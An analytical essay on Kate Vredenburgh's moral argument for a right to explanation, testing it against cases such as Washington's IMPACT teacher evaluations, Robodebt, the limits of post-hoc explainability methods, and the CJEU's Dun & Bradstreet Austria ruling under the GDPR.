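# Kate Vredenburgh on explainability requirements in AI governance

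## Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

A right to explanation would entitle people to learn how and why an institution reached a decision about them. Most of the debate about it concerns software. Banks use AI to turn down borrowers, landlords run automated background checks on would-be tenants, and judges consult AI systems when deciding whether to refuse bail. The people affected often get little explanation.

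Kate Vredenburgh is an associate professor of philosophy at the London School of Economics. She received her doctorate from Harvard in 2019, according to her LSE staff page, *Dr Kate Vredenburgh*. In a 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*, she said her interest in the question came from the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, and from the common experience of facing a powerful institution without understanding what it is doing.

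In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) defends a moral right that would hold regardless of what statutes say. The Journal of Political Philosophy published the paper online in 2021 and in print in 2022, and the preprint contains the same argument at length.

### Opacity in Washington and in Kafka

The right to explanation addresses what Vredenburgh calls opacity, which occurs when people subject to a decision cannot find out, or cannot understand, how the institution made it. Opacity can result from secrecy, as when a company treats its code as a trade secret, or from complexity, as when even the officials who use a model cannot say what drives its output. Often both contribute.

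Her main real-life case is IMPACT, which Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its public-school teachers. The schools had done badly for years, with only eight percent of eighth graders performing at grade level in math. Vredenburgh describes IMPACT as a complex, proprietary model that the firm Mathematica Policy Research built to identify weak teachers, and says that the teachers the city fired could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a math teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the district could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

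That description needs some correcting, because the statistical model was only one component of the IMPACT evaluation system. The National Research Council's *Improving Teacher Quality* (2015) lists the others, chiefly classroom observations by principals and by experienced outside teachers. Only those who taught math or reading in grades 4 through 8 received a "value-added" score, a statistical estimate of the teacher's own effect on students' test results. The score made up half of their overall rating at first and 35 percent from 2012–13. A teacher could be dismissed immediately after one overall rating of "ineffective". In one round of firings, 26 of the 165 teachers dismissed for poor performance had value-added data in their evaluations, according to Education Next's *Professor Pallas’s Inept, Irresponsible Attack on DCPS*, a defence of the school district.

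Whether the model was secret is also disputed. Vredenburgh takes Bax's question from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Resch (2016) responded to the book in *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD* on behalf of the people who had built the model, pointing to five public technical reports on it, covering 2010 to 2014, and to free program code very similar to what the district used. At the time of the 165 dismissals, though, outsiders had less information. According to the Hechinger Report's *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations*, the district's website offered only a guidebook from October 2009, and nobody could tell from it whether Mathematica had actually calculated the scores as the guidebook described.

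The example is messier than Vredenburgh makes it, but it still works. A technical report on a statistical model removes the secrecy but leaves most of the complexity, though a math teacher might understand more of the report than most teachers would. Another part of the IMPACT rating came from formal classroom observations. After each one, the guidelines called for a conference with the teacher within 15 days and then a written report with scores and comments on every standard. Teachers were supposed to get reasons for that part of the rating, so Bax's complaint applies to the part that came from the statistical model.

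Vredenburgh's second example is Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police arrest Josef K., who never learns the charge or the rules of the procedure, and the authorities execute him about a year later. Vredenburgh notes that the outcome feels both arbitrary and inevitable, and she attributes both to opacity. It is arbitrary because people who do not know the rules cannot set out to obey them, and inevitable because K. cannot contest anything and so cannot show that he is innocent.

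### What it takes to be a right

Josef K.'s case alone does not establish a right to an explanation, even though something has gone badly wrong for him. To argue for the right, Vredenburgh borrows the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as "constraints on the discretion of individuals or institutions to act". Freedom of association, for instance, gives people control over the company they keep and stops the powerful from interfering when like-minded people gather to push a political cause. Such constraints need a justification because they burden whoever has to observe them and may also hurt third parties, or even the people they protect.

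On this account, a proposed right must pass three tests. It must protect a morally weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat. It must be necessary, which for Vredenburgh means only that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would. And the burdens it imposes must be tolerable.

Vredenburgh uses "tolerable" in the sense of Scanlon's contractualism, the view that an arrangement is acceptable if it can be justified to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it. To apply this test, one first asks what people could reasonably complain about in a world without the right, and what it would take to meet those complaints. One then asks who would have a complaint if the right were in force. These might be the officials and firms that must do the explaining, or people who would have gained from a more accurate but less explicable system. If some of their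 complaints are as serious as the ones the right removes, the case for the right fails.

This differs from a cost-benefit analysis. Vredenburgh told Stanford HAI that one that ignores the moral importance of explanations may simply support the status quo, in which employers need not say why they fire people and courts use proprietary algorithms. A right gives individuals standing to object to a system that violates it, even if the system is better overall. Whether explanations pass the cost test depends on what kind of explanation an institution has to give, and Vredenburgh settles the two questions together.

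### Informed self-advocacy

The right protects the interest that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities she groups under representation, agency and accountability.

Representation means presenting one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. In public life, people have an interest in an equal opportunity to influence decisions, while from a private organisation they can generally demand only that it take their interests into account. Representation matters partly because it gives people control over rules that shape their lives, and partly because they are often the best judges of what is good for them, which a distant official will tend to guess wrong.

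Agency and accountability both concern rules that already exist. People who know what a position requires can exercise agency by taking steps, perhaps over years, to qualify for it. Accountability concerns mistakes and unfair treatment that somebody ought to put right. Vredenburgh connects the two by observing that it is rational to organise years of one's life around a rule only if one can be reasonably confident of getting errors corrected. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports a case in Washington that illustrates this. Mathematica, the district's contractor, miscalculated the scores of a tenth of the 440 teachers who had them in 2012–13. Twenty-two teachers got a lower rating than they should have and 22 a higher one, and one teacher lost a job because of the error. Planning around the district's criteria could not have protected that teacher from the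 contractor's arithmetical mistake.

Vredenburgh argues that these abilities carry so much moral weight because people live under a certain kind of institution, and she does not claim that they would in every possible society. The interest in informed self-advocacy is in this way like an interest in fair access to credit, which comes from living where people need private property to carry out their plans. A right to life, by contrast, rests on stable features of human nature.

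Vredenburgh is concerned with hierarchical institutions, where authority is unequal and knowledge is scattered. People higher up can impose duties, back them with sanctions, and use their discretion to decide who gets what, sometimes for bad reasons. People subject to the rules see only parts of them. Those at the top have a poor grasp of what the people below want or need, so even well-meaning decision-makers have reason to listen to the people they govern.

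Hierarchies also do a great deal of good by letting people produce things at scale, and Vredenburgh does not think every difference in power justifies a burdensome remedy. The right she defends applies only where the hierarchy is also non-voluntary. Non-voluntary hierarchies include institutions, public or private, whose coercive or manipulative power people cannot avoid. They also include institutions that distribute goods that matter to justice, because going without such goods is too harmful to count as a free choice.

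This last part of the definition is rather open to interpretation. It clearly covers a criminal court. An applicant to a single supermarket chain could seemingly go elsewhere, but that achieves little if the other chains in town screen people with the same test. Vredenburgh deliberately leaves the boundary open because she stays neutral on exactly how much fairness and legitimacy require in the economic domain.

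Where the definition does apply, she argues that an institution without informed self-advocacy fails by standards most people already accept. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to avoid it by conforming to the rules. Competition for scarce goods is fair only if the competitors can conform to the rules about equally well. The second standard is comparative, so it might be met if all applicants were equally ignorant of the rules, but they seldom are, because some know an insider and some can pay for advice.

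Scanlon's first test also requires that the interest be under threat. The threat comes from power and complexity, the same two features that make the interest important. Power lets decision-makers keep their reasons to themselves, and complexity makes those reasons hard to see even when nobody is hiding them. Algorithms have given both a new form. For example, a gig-work platform can automatically drop a worker whose algorithmically generated rating falls below some level, without a manager having to say anything.

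Vredenburgh concludes from this that the right must be a claim in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense, meaning that someone else has a duty to provide the explanation. If it were only a liberty to seek explanations, the district could still refuse to give Sarah Bax one.

### Kyle Behm and the difference between evidence and explanation

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that we should demand explanations, since evidence of wrongdoing might be enough. Such evidence is less burdensome for decision-makers to produce, and auditors already find and publish some of it. Vredenburgh tests this objection with a case that at first seems to support it.

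In 2012, Kyle Behm, a college student, applied for an hourly job at a Kroger supermarket, which turned him down after he took a personality test designed by the company Kronos. Nobody ever explained to Behm why he was rejected, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. The score was enough to prompt his father Roland, a former in-house lawyer at Nokia according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*, to file discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency added the complaints against Kroger and another chain, PetSmart, to an existing investigation. Lowe's, a third company named in the charges, later said that it had changed its online application to make it easier to consider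 people with mental health disabilities.

Vredenburgh answers by imagining other Kyles, identical except that their fathers are not lawyers. She thinks most of them would never have filed anything. O'Neil makes much the same point in *Personality Tests Are Failing American Workers* (Bloomberg View, 2018), with more detail about how lucky Behm was. Most people who fail such a test never learn that they failed, but Behm found out through a friend at Kroger. He also recognised some of the questions from a mental health assessment he had taken while in treatment. His father had him apply to six more companies that used the same test, and he failed it each time, which showed a pattern across seven employers.

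An ordinary applicant sees very little of this. Researchers for Upturn's *Essential Work* applied online to 15 large employers of hourly workers around Washington. They could record every step an applicant sees, including psychometric tests, but not how the employers ranked or scored anyone.

Behm got his evidence by luck. Vredenburgh's more important claim is that non-experts often cannot tell from the evidence they have that anything is wrong. Her example is the use of credit scores in hiring. Suppose a woman learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She probably does not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, and she is even less likely to know that it is a doubtful sign. Unless she knows why the employer used the score, she has nothing to dispute. She needs a statement of why the employer thinks the criterion is appropriate, which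 Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation.

The same reasoning applies to the "red" score. O'Neil writes that personality tests for low-wage jobs aim to find people who will stay. If Kroger had been required to disclose this, any applicant could have asked what staying in the job has to do with a statement such as "Over the course of the day, I can experience many mood changes", an example from ABA Journal of what test-takers must agree or disagree with. An applicant with bipolar disorder would probably have been quick to ask. Turning that question into a charge under the Americans with Disabilities Act still takes some legal knowledge, which is one reason Vredenburgh wants explanations to come with free expert help.

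Vredenburgh thinks the comparison with other information is easier in the case of agency. People who want to change an outcome need to know what causes it, and they can't learn that from a correlation. Even if borrowers with few credit cards tend to repay their loans, cancelling a card may not make a borrower more likely to repay.

The Behm case does not show that explanations are strictly indispensable. Kyle Behm's father managed without one, and a critic could say that other people in Kyle's position lack a lawyer rather than an explanation. This is compatible with Vredenburgh's argument, because her test is only whether explanations protect people better than the alternatives, and she describes them as "typically" necessary. She also writes in a footnote that protections against discrimination may be morally unusual in the labour market, so the example does not prove that employers owe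 explanations for all or most of their decisions. In the Stanford interview she allowed that an employer may owe a rejected candidate only a broad outline of the reasons.

### Officials as well as algorithms

None of these steps depends on a computer. The bureaucracies Kafka wrote about also had hierarchy, scattered knowledge and no exit, and Vredenburgh says explicitly that her argument covers any institution whose fairness and legitimacy depend on informed self-advocacy. She adds that algorithms make the stakes more vivid.

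*Explanation and agency* (2022) also defends this view, which it calls the symmetry thesis, that there is no special reason to have a right to explanation when machines decide. But it starts from a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we do not understand. Vredenburgh's right is narrower, because it holds only against institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, and she gives a more definite account of what people would do with the explanation.

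Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies to human and automated decisions alike. A welfare office would not meet its duty by replacing its eligibility software with caseworkers who apply an unpublished manual, or by keeping the software and having an official sign off on each result. In Washington, 139 of the 165 teachers dismissed in that round had no value-added score, but on Vredenburgh's view they had as good a claim to the reasons for their dismissal as the 26 who had one.

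## Which explanations are owed, and what interpretability methods supply

Vredenburgh works out what an institution has to explain by asking what people would do with the explanation. *The Right to Explanation* distinguishes three ways of explaining an action. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved the person who acted. A causal explanation gives what caused the action, which need not be a reason. For example, Aruna may fail to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of an action.

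Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe causal and normative explanations, and that both must include the relevant rule so that nobody has to guess it. She mostly leaves out decision-makers' motives, because they are hard to establish in a single case and a pattern across many decisions is often better evidence of unfairness.

### Reasons for a rule and ways to satisfy it

A rule-based normative explanation consists of the rule and the main reasons why the rule, or its application, is appropriate. People need it for two parts of informed self-advocacy: representing their interests to decision-makers and holding decision-makers to account. Vredenburgh's example is the repeal of net neutrality, the US requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. US agencies publish their reasons when they ask the public to comment on a proposed rule, and the Federal Communications Commission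 sought comments on the repeal in 2017. Vredenburgh imagines the commission asking only whether providers should have to treat all traffic equally. Many people would not have understood the question or known what to weigh in answering it. With the agency's reasons, they can consider whether those reasons are good and how they bear on their interests.

Vredenburgh's standard is less demanding than philosophers' accounts of public justification, which require institutions to give reasons that every citizen should find acceptable. An agency could meet Vredenburgh's standard with a poor reason, such as the employer's assumption that a credit score indicates trustworthiness, but people can challenge such a reason once it is disclosed.

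A rule-based causal explanation supports agency, the ability to plan around the rules. It states the rule and describes what people in general can do to bring about the outcome the rule rewards. A loan rule rewards repayment, so the lender would have to describe what helps borrowers repay. This differs from explaining how the lender's model arrived at one applicant's score, and Vredenburgh expressly separates her proposal from those that would have institutions explain the model.

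She has in mind the proposal Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation states which inputs would have had to be different, with the rest unchanged, for the model to give another output. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. Wachter and her colleagues wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain how a model with millions of variables works.

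Their own example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got a loan with an income of £45,000. Suppose that she also pays £15,000 a year on existing debts, and that the lender refuses anyone whose repayments exceed a third of income. With some invented reasons added, the lender could explain the refusal in these three ways:

| Explanation | What the lender would tell her | What she could do with it |
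|---|---|---|
| Rule-based normative | We refuse applicants whose repayments exceed a third of their income, because one unexpected bill often pushes such borrowers into default. | Dispute the reason, or argue that the lender misapplied the rule |
| Rule-based causal | Our limit is a third of income. Borrowers generally bring their repayments down, and default less, if they clear their most expensive debts first. | Plan for a later application |
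| Counterfactual | Your income is £30,000. With £45,000 and everything else unchanged, you would have got the loan. | Check the income figure, or try to earn £15,000 more |

A counterfactual can be true of a model whatever the facts about borrowers are. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. They count it as a strength that a lender can give a counterfactual without knowing about cause and effect in the world. But this falls short for Vredenburgh's purposes, because the applicant doesn't learn why her income matters, or whether it should.

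Counterfactuals are still useful. If the lender has recorded the wrong income, a counterfactual will show the applicant the mistake at once. And if the model rewards something that has little to do with repaying, following the counterfactual may get her the loan when sound advice about debt would not. Vredenburgh partly covers this by requiring the rule as well as the causes, because a scoring system may favour one route to creditworthiness over another. She also likes causal explanations because they discourage gaming, such as a university climbing a ranking by building recreational facilities that leave its students no better off. But discouraging gaming mainly benefits third parties, and an applicant who simply wants the loan could reasonably ask for the counterfactual too.

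### The cost dilemma

Both of the explanations Vredenburgh requires must be true and intelligible, and she recognises that these aims can conflict. If the lender simplifies an explanation, it may leave out the factor that mattered, and the applicant then acts on advice that doesn't help her. If it includes everything, only experts and people who can afford to hire them will understand the explanation. Tailoring an explanation to each applicant would cost the lender too much, because it would have to collect a great deal of data about applicants, document the details of every decision and pay people to write the explanations.

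Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people a high-level description of their rules, and free expert help in using it. For algorithms, she relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program, and having one does not guarantee having another. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs, which here means knowing that repayments above a third of income lead to refusal. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. It matters to astronomers, for instance, because cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope carried by a balloon.

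Vredenburgh asks only for functional transparency. The lender can provide it without teaching anyone to read code or reconstructing each run. It can also keep using a complex model for its accuracy while explaining decisions through simpler rules. She thinks organisations work much the same way. Officials improvise in grey areas, so the rules only approximately describe what they do, but the rules can still explain and justify their decisions.

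Some unfairness is invisible at this level. Creel gives the example of software that predicts reoffending from prior arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased, but the bias won't be visible in the rule or the code. Detecting it requires knowing how the police collected the data. A normative explanation would help somewhat, because a court would have to state why it treats arrests as a sign of future crime, and a defence lawyer could challenge that reasoning.

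### Dividing by 26

Vredenburgh's main example of a case where a general rule is enough is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Under the method described in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the government used tax records to calculate a person's average fortnightly pay for the year, then compared it with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to either show that they had not under-reported their pay or repay part of the benefit.

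Vredenburgh's preprint describes the algorithm as dividing by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission refers to a 26th of annual income.

For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13. Her annual pay is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, so the system counts $1,000 as undeclared income in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (an invented rate), the government demands $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in total, although she owes nothing. Dividing by 24 instead of 26 would have made the average $1,083 and the demand about $7,040.

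A letter demanding $6,500 gives her little information. If she learns that the government divided her annual pay by 26, she can see the mistake herself and prove it with her payslips. Vredenburgh's point is that she does not need a record of how the system handled her file. Many other people were in a similar position, since almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income, according to departmental data described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

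But public knowledge of the rule did not stop the scheme. Critics were attacking the averaging by the end of 2016, yet it continued, with a pause in 2017, until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. During that time, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, found the scheme consistent with legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Ministers had also lacked an explanation, because the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not disclose the averaging. Vredenburgh herself says an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process.

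Robodebt is also an easy case for her. Any official could have stated its central rule, a single division, so the obstacle to explaining it was almost entirely secrecy rather than complexity. A subtler error in the same welfare system lasted much longer. As Ombudsman, Anderson (2023) reported in *Lessons in lawfulness* that the welfare agency had unlawfully spread people's pay over two or more fortnights from at least 2003 until the law changed in December 2020. This practice was separate from Robodebt's averaging. Stating a high-level rule such as "we count your earnings fortnight by fortnight" would not have exposed it.

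### When nobody can state the rule

Even engineers can't tell what rule a large neural network follows by inspecting it. Vredenburgh points to surrogate models, which are simple models built to imitate complex ones. An engineer runs many cases through the complex model, records its answers and fits a readable model to them, such as a short decision tree. The engineer then gives both models new cases and counts how often they agree.

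Suppose a lender's surrogate agrees with its model on 94 percent of 10,000 new cases. Of the 600 errors, 300 might fall in a group of 1,000 applicants, perhaps recent immigrants with short credit histories. The surrogate would then misdescribe the decision for 30 percent of that group, compared with 3.3 percent of the other 9,000 applicants.

The lender has both models' decisions for every applicant, so it can find these errors by comparing them. It could report the rate of agreement for each group and send the 600 mismatches to a human. The 9,400 matches are harder to check because the two models can reject the same applicant for different reasons. The lender would then give her a rule that correctly predicts the decision but misstates the reason for it. She might spend a year satisfying that rule and still be rejected by the complex model. Vredenburgh acknowledges that simple models may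 give people an illusion of understanding, which a decision-maker could exploit.

Creel describes a similar gap in LIME, a technique that fits a simple model around a single decision. It might give a doctor a short list of symptoms, such as sneezing and headache without fatigue, as the basis for a flu diagnosis. The diagnostic system weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors and never used such a list. Creel still counts this as a type of functional transparency, useful for spotting odd correlations, but it covers only the system's behaviour near that one decision.

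Vredenburgh wrote in 2021 that explanations of algorithmic decisions are "both possible and cheap". Later research makes that hard to accept for complex models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the evidence against methods that explain a model after the fact. One result is that SHAP, a popular method that assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output, can provably do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a neural network behaves. Proofs from 2024 and 2025 show that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Other researchers found that many popular methods give unstable explanations.

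An explanation is still easy to produce, but checking that it is right can take a lot of work. Vredenburgh's argument that the burden of explanation is tolerable doesn't account for that work.

Oh nonetheless defends these methods for science, where researchers can treat an approximate explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Oh assumes that researchers can access the model, and sets proprietary systems aside. A borrower who is refused a loan usually faces a proprietary model and cannot experiment on it. The proofs do not rule out good explanations of particular models, and Oh reports that methods designed for a specific task can do much better than general-purpose ones. A lender would have to show that its own method does.

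### Free experts, human or artificial

People may not understand even a faithful explanation, so Vredenburgh adds a claim to free help from experts and advocates. She cites an Indiana pilot programme that automated welfare eligibility decisions. People received denial notices for "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson pointed out that they had once been able to call a caseworker and ask which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. Experts also see many cases. If job applicants like Kyle Behm had all gone to the same advocate, the advocate could have noticed that employers kept turning them away.

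In *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, Munch and Bjerring (2024) cite Vredenburgh's paper, identify skilled labour as the main expense of a right to explanation, and ask whether language models could do the work. In their example, a hospital uses an opaque model to classify tumours and applies SHAP to it. Medical experts write explanations of the SHAP results for a range of imagined questions, and the hospital trains a language model on these explanations to answer real patients' questions.

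Munch and Bjerring think this could cut costs considerably but also raise ethical problems. Patients who phrase questions well would get better answers, and a text-only system cannot detect when someone looks confused. The language model might also invent explanations or leak confidential data. Having humans check every answer would bring back much of the cost, so Munch and Bjerring suggest human review of high-stakes explanations and a random sample of the rest.

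Rewording an explanation with a language model does not correct its errors. If the SHAP values misdescribe the tumour model, patients get a fluent, personalised version of the mistake. If a hospital or bank instead has a language model make the decision and then asks it for its reasons, those reasons are also generated text, and researchers have found that they can misrepresent what produced the answer. Officials rationalise their decisions too, so Vredenburgh's preference for rules and patterns over stated motives is a sensible precaution in both cases.

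Her optimism is better justified where an institution already has a rule it can state. A language model that helps someone through a benefits manual can make mistakes, but an advocate can check its answers against the manual. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, a 2026 conference paper, also presents language models as promising, because surrogates and counterfactuals often don't provide the conversational explanations users expect.

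### Ruling out opaque procedures

Vredenburgh doubts that free experts will leave many cases unsolved, but she accepts for the sake of argument that some systems will only ever have abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. Whether an institution may use such a system depends first on the stakes, since the right does not apply when they are low. When the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, such as punishments or welfare payments, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to follow the rules. She also thinks the case for human experts is stronger in those situations.

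Vredenburgh allows more abstract explanations for high-stakes benefits, such as jobs, because her standard for fair competition is comparative. The free experts could then be AI systems, leaving human help for people who need to appeal.

Vredenburgh then asks how much depends on informed self-advocacy in a particular society. Where poorer people need loans to get an education, mistakes in lending matter more, and lenders owe more personalised explanations. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, each model would matter less and a more general explanation would be enough.

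The surrogate with 94 percent agreement would have trouble meeting either standard. If credit is a benefit, explanations can be rough, but they should be about equally rough for everyone. This surrogate gives one group a wrong explanation nine times as often as the rest. If credit is an entitlement, the lender has to give applicants a real opportunity to understand the rules, and Vredenburgh does not say how accurate a surrogate must be for that. If regulators require high accuracy, the evidence on faithfulness suggests they would have to prohibit more systems than she seems to have expected.

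## How existing law compares with her account

Vredenburgh says fairly little about the law, and her comments predate the EU's AI Act. In a footnote to *The Right to Explanation*, she writes that the GDPR's "arguable establishment of a legal right to explanation" supports her moral case. In her interview with Stanford HAI, she goes a bit further, saying that the GDPR seems to require any automated decision to be explainable to the person affected.

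She mostly cites existing law to show that institutions can explain themselves without undue burden. In the UK, official guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and records of the reasons for any action, and employers must give particular reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. She also notes two grounds in UK common law for making officials give reasons: to show others how the body is likely to decide in future, and to let the person affected see whether there is a ground of appeal. These two grounds are close to what she calls agency and accountability. But the duties were designed for human decision-makers who can usually state their reasons, so they provide little evidence of how burdensome it is to explain a complex model.

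She also thinks that a duty to explain gives us reason to revisit laws that protect opaque decision-making, such as intellectual property law, though she doesn't propose a specific reform. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a relevant case, in which Wisconsin's courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, where the decision also had a separate rationale. Vredenburgh's standard is strictest for punishments, so on her account a secret score used in sentencing would presumably be among the first things to reconsider.

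### Credit refusals and hiring patterns in the United States

Vredenburgh observes that US law treats lenders and employers differently. Lenders must give the "principal reasons" for every adverse decision. Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out this duty, requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on the rule lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

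If a US lender refuses anyone whose repayments exceed a third of their income, its notice to a rejected borrower could say "excessive obligations in relation to income" without mentioning the limit or the reason for it. This is less than either of the explanations Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. US credit law therefore shows that listing the main factors is practical for lenders, but it doesn't show that giving and defending their rules would be.

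The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, said in 2022 guidance that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The duty remains in the statute and in Regulation B, but lenders with opaque models now have less official advice on how to meet it.

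US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns in hiring, and employers generally don't have to explain each rejection. Vredenburgh cites a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that treats a group's hiring rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the second rate is 60 percent of the first, and the employer then has to justify its hiring practice.

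She defends the difference between credit and hiring on the grounds that credit is an entitlement and that one refusal of credit matters more than one employer's rejection. In the Stanford interview, she suggested that society may also accept fewer explanations in hiring because efficiency matters so much in the private sector.

This defence is weaker when many employers use the same test. A rejected borrower can sometimes go to another bank, but Kyle Behm failed one such test at seven companies, so each rejection was part of a larger exclusion. The pattern approach also requires hiring data, which applicants rarely have, and it misses unreasonable rules that affect every group about equally. For example, an employer could reject people for low credit scores without having to say why, provided the rejections didn't fall more heavily on a protected group.

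Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has been able to rely on it yet.

### What the GDPR says, and why scholars disagreed

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require organisations to disclose certain automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when a person asks what it is doing with their data.

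Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation, but Recital 71, part of the preamble, says people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves. Górski reports that some scholars therefore saw only a limited right to be informed, while others saw a full right to explanation.

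Articles 13 and 15 use the same wording, which made this harder to resolve. An organisation normally sends an Article 13 notice before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe how the system works in general. If the words mean the same thing in Article 15, a rejected borrower learns nothing about her own case. Some national courts came close to this view. An appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the weights a system gives to factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position in one case. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, thought people should also get the reasons for their own result.

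Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 doesn't apply unless the employee rubber-stamps the recommendation. The EU's top court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that buys it relies heavily on it.

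### CK and the €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

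Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more, and the agency objected that the information was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that ruling but declined to, although the agency had given her nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

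The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. This is much the same as Vredenburgh's argument from accountability.

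The Vienna court's expert thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and other technical details. According to the Court of Justice, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The agency also can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. CK has to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used.

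In one respect, the Court seems to demand more than Vredenburgh does. She accepts high-level rules that are only approximately true of a complex model, but the Court requires the principles "actually applied". A surrogate model that correctly predicts a refusal but gives the wrong reason for it would probably not comply. The difference matters in CK's case, where "equal weighting" is easy to understand but didn't seem to fit the result. The Court said the agency would have to explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the one behind the refusal.

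The judgment is less demanding than Vredenburgh's account in another respect, because it doesn't clearly require an explanation of the reasons for a rule. The Court said it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. From that counterfactual explanation, CK might learn that she would have passed with a different address, but not why her address should matter.

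Counterfactuals can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that people can't reliably infer how a model behaves from a counterfactual unless it holds across a range of similar cases. The paper proposes giving people that range. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that saving more will get her the loan only if she saves enough and doesn't open a checking account.

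EU guidelines on automated decisions come closer to Vredenburgh's view. Górski reports that they call on organisations to explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent. But guidelines aren't binding, and the passage the Court cites calls for the rationale behind a decision *or* the criteria used, so an organisation could argue that giving the criteria is enough.

### Trade secrets and small contracts

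The judgment also limits trade secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state can't decide the outcome in advance.

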